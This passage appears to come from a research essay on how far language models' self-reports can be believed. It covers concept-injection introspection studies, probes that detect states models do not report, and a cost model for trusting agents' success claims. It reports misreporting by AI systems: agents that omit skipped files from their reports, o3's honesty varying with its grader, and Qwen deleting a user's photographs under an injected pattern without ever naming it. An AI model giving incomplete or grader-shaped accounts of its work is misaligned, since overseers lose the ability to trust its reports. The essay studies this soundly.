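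The same training seems to suppress true reports. When the researchers removed the activity pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, it detected far more injections. If half the trials have an injection, the information its answers gave about whether one was present rose from 0.06 to 0.28 bits. Qwen2.5-32B's inner layers also carried a clear signal of the injection, but it faded before the output. A document explaining how a model might detect such a signal made Qwen's answers much more informative, but it lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%.

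### What does a "yes" report?

A model may detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Qwen3-235B named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and about three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". In one setting, it also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not directly alter its internal activity. Models often reported this as an injected thought, even when they could choose an option that described it correctly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. If so, such a report would still be evidence of a disturbance, but not that the model had inspected its own thoughts.

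Some of these tasks may also be easier than they sound. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one it was. Early in pretraining, the model answered at chance, although a simple probe could find the sentence 98.3% of the time. By the end, the model was right 89.6% of the time. It had learned to report something that was already easy to detect, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could explain a complicated decision.

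A model's failure to report a state can be just as misleading. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Whether a model with this pattern feels anything is a separate question. Under its influence, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs instead of turning on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials, compared with at most 29% under a similar pattern for sadness. When asked what had changed, the model never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a probe could tell the pain and sadness patterns apart with at least 98% accuracy as the model began its report.

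Models can learn to make such reports. After training on 80 tasks, Ferrara's smaller models named the injected state every time on new tasks. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name injected concepts, including some that weren't used in training. Both results support the first half of Perez and Long's proposal. The second half requires the skill to extend to new kinds of state, and Ferrara found little sign of that. Models trained to report some states often reported no state when a different one was injected, or named a similar state from training.

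Injected patterns are artificial, and the evidence about ordinary states is mixed, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models predicted their own behavior in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on records of that behavior could, but they struggled to predict long outputs, such as stories. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have some special access to their own tendencies. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no such advantage in 21 open models' judgments about language.

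An accurate self-report may also rest on clues that anyone could use. One model correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) attributes this to surface features of the text the model had just written. Ratings on a scale don't solve the problem either. In *Don't Ask* (2026), eight models rated four of their own states over ten turns of conversation. Only the wellbeing ratings showed a consistent link with a probe of the same state, and the link was weak.

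### Testimony or an instrument reading?

We check whether a thermometer is calibrated. With a human informant, we also ask whether they are sincere and in a position to know, and we challenge them and accept corrections. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes this distinction from the philosophers Miranda Fricker and Edward Craig, and argues that people treat AI systems as informants in practice.

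The best argument for questioning a model, rather than just reading its output as one would read a thermometer, is that questioning produces more evidence. For example, a user can ask an agent which files it skipped. Greenblatt found that models often admitted such gaps when asked directly, and a user who relied only on the agent's first report would miss the admission.

By contrast, *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits the text of human testimony but not its standing, because no one takes responsibility for the model's statements as someone does for a human witness's. A person or institution that adopts the output can supply the missing review and correction. Treating the output as an instrument reading avoids the problem. Researchers then need only measure how often the model makes a statement in each state of the world, without deciding whether it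 is sincere or has a mind. This works even for the reversed reporter, which says the opposite of what is true.

The instrument view is better for deciding how much to believe a model's statement. Sincerity matters to the reader only because it affects how often the model's statements are true. But models are unusually sensitive to how people use them. OLMo changed its answer when asked for one word, and o3's honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader. A measured accuracy rate therefore applies only to similar questions in similar settings.

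Follow-up questions can provide more evidence. Suppose agents that skipped files admit it 80% of the time when asked directly, and agents that read everything never say they skipped any. Then the answer "no, I read them all" has a likelihood ratio of 5, even if the original report had a ratio near 1. The 80% figure would have to come from tests, because training could also change how agents answer the follow-up.

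### Why not ignore everything a model says?

Ignoring a statement means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which is often wrong. In the robot-control tests, a claim of success from GPT-6 Astra had a ratio of about 6.5. Assuming that a statement is false goes further, since it requires a model that makes the claim more often when it is false than when it is true.

Suppose checking a program costs $1, releasing a broken one costs $10, and a fifth of programs are broken. Releasing every program unchecked then costs an average of $2 per program, and checking every program costs $1. If the agent is the fallible but honest reporter, a reader can release the programs it marks "works" and check only those it marks "fails", at an average cost of $0.42, which is less than half the cost of the best policy that ignores the reports.

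The reader may worry that the agent is the constant reporter. If the chance of this is below about 37%, releasing a program marked "works" still leads to a smaller loss on average than checking it. But if a broken release caused a loss of 100, the reader should check every program, even with the honest reporter, because 2.6% of the programs it marks "works" are broken.

Distrust can also make reports worse. In the signaling games, senders gain nothing from being informative once receivers ignore them. With language models, the developer chooses the rewards, and a developer whose customers ignore an agent's reports has little reason to pay for checking them during training.
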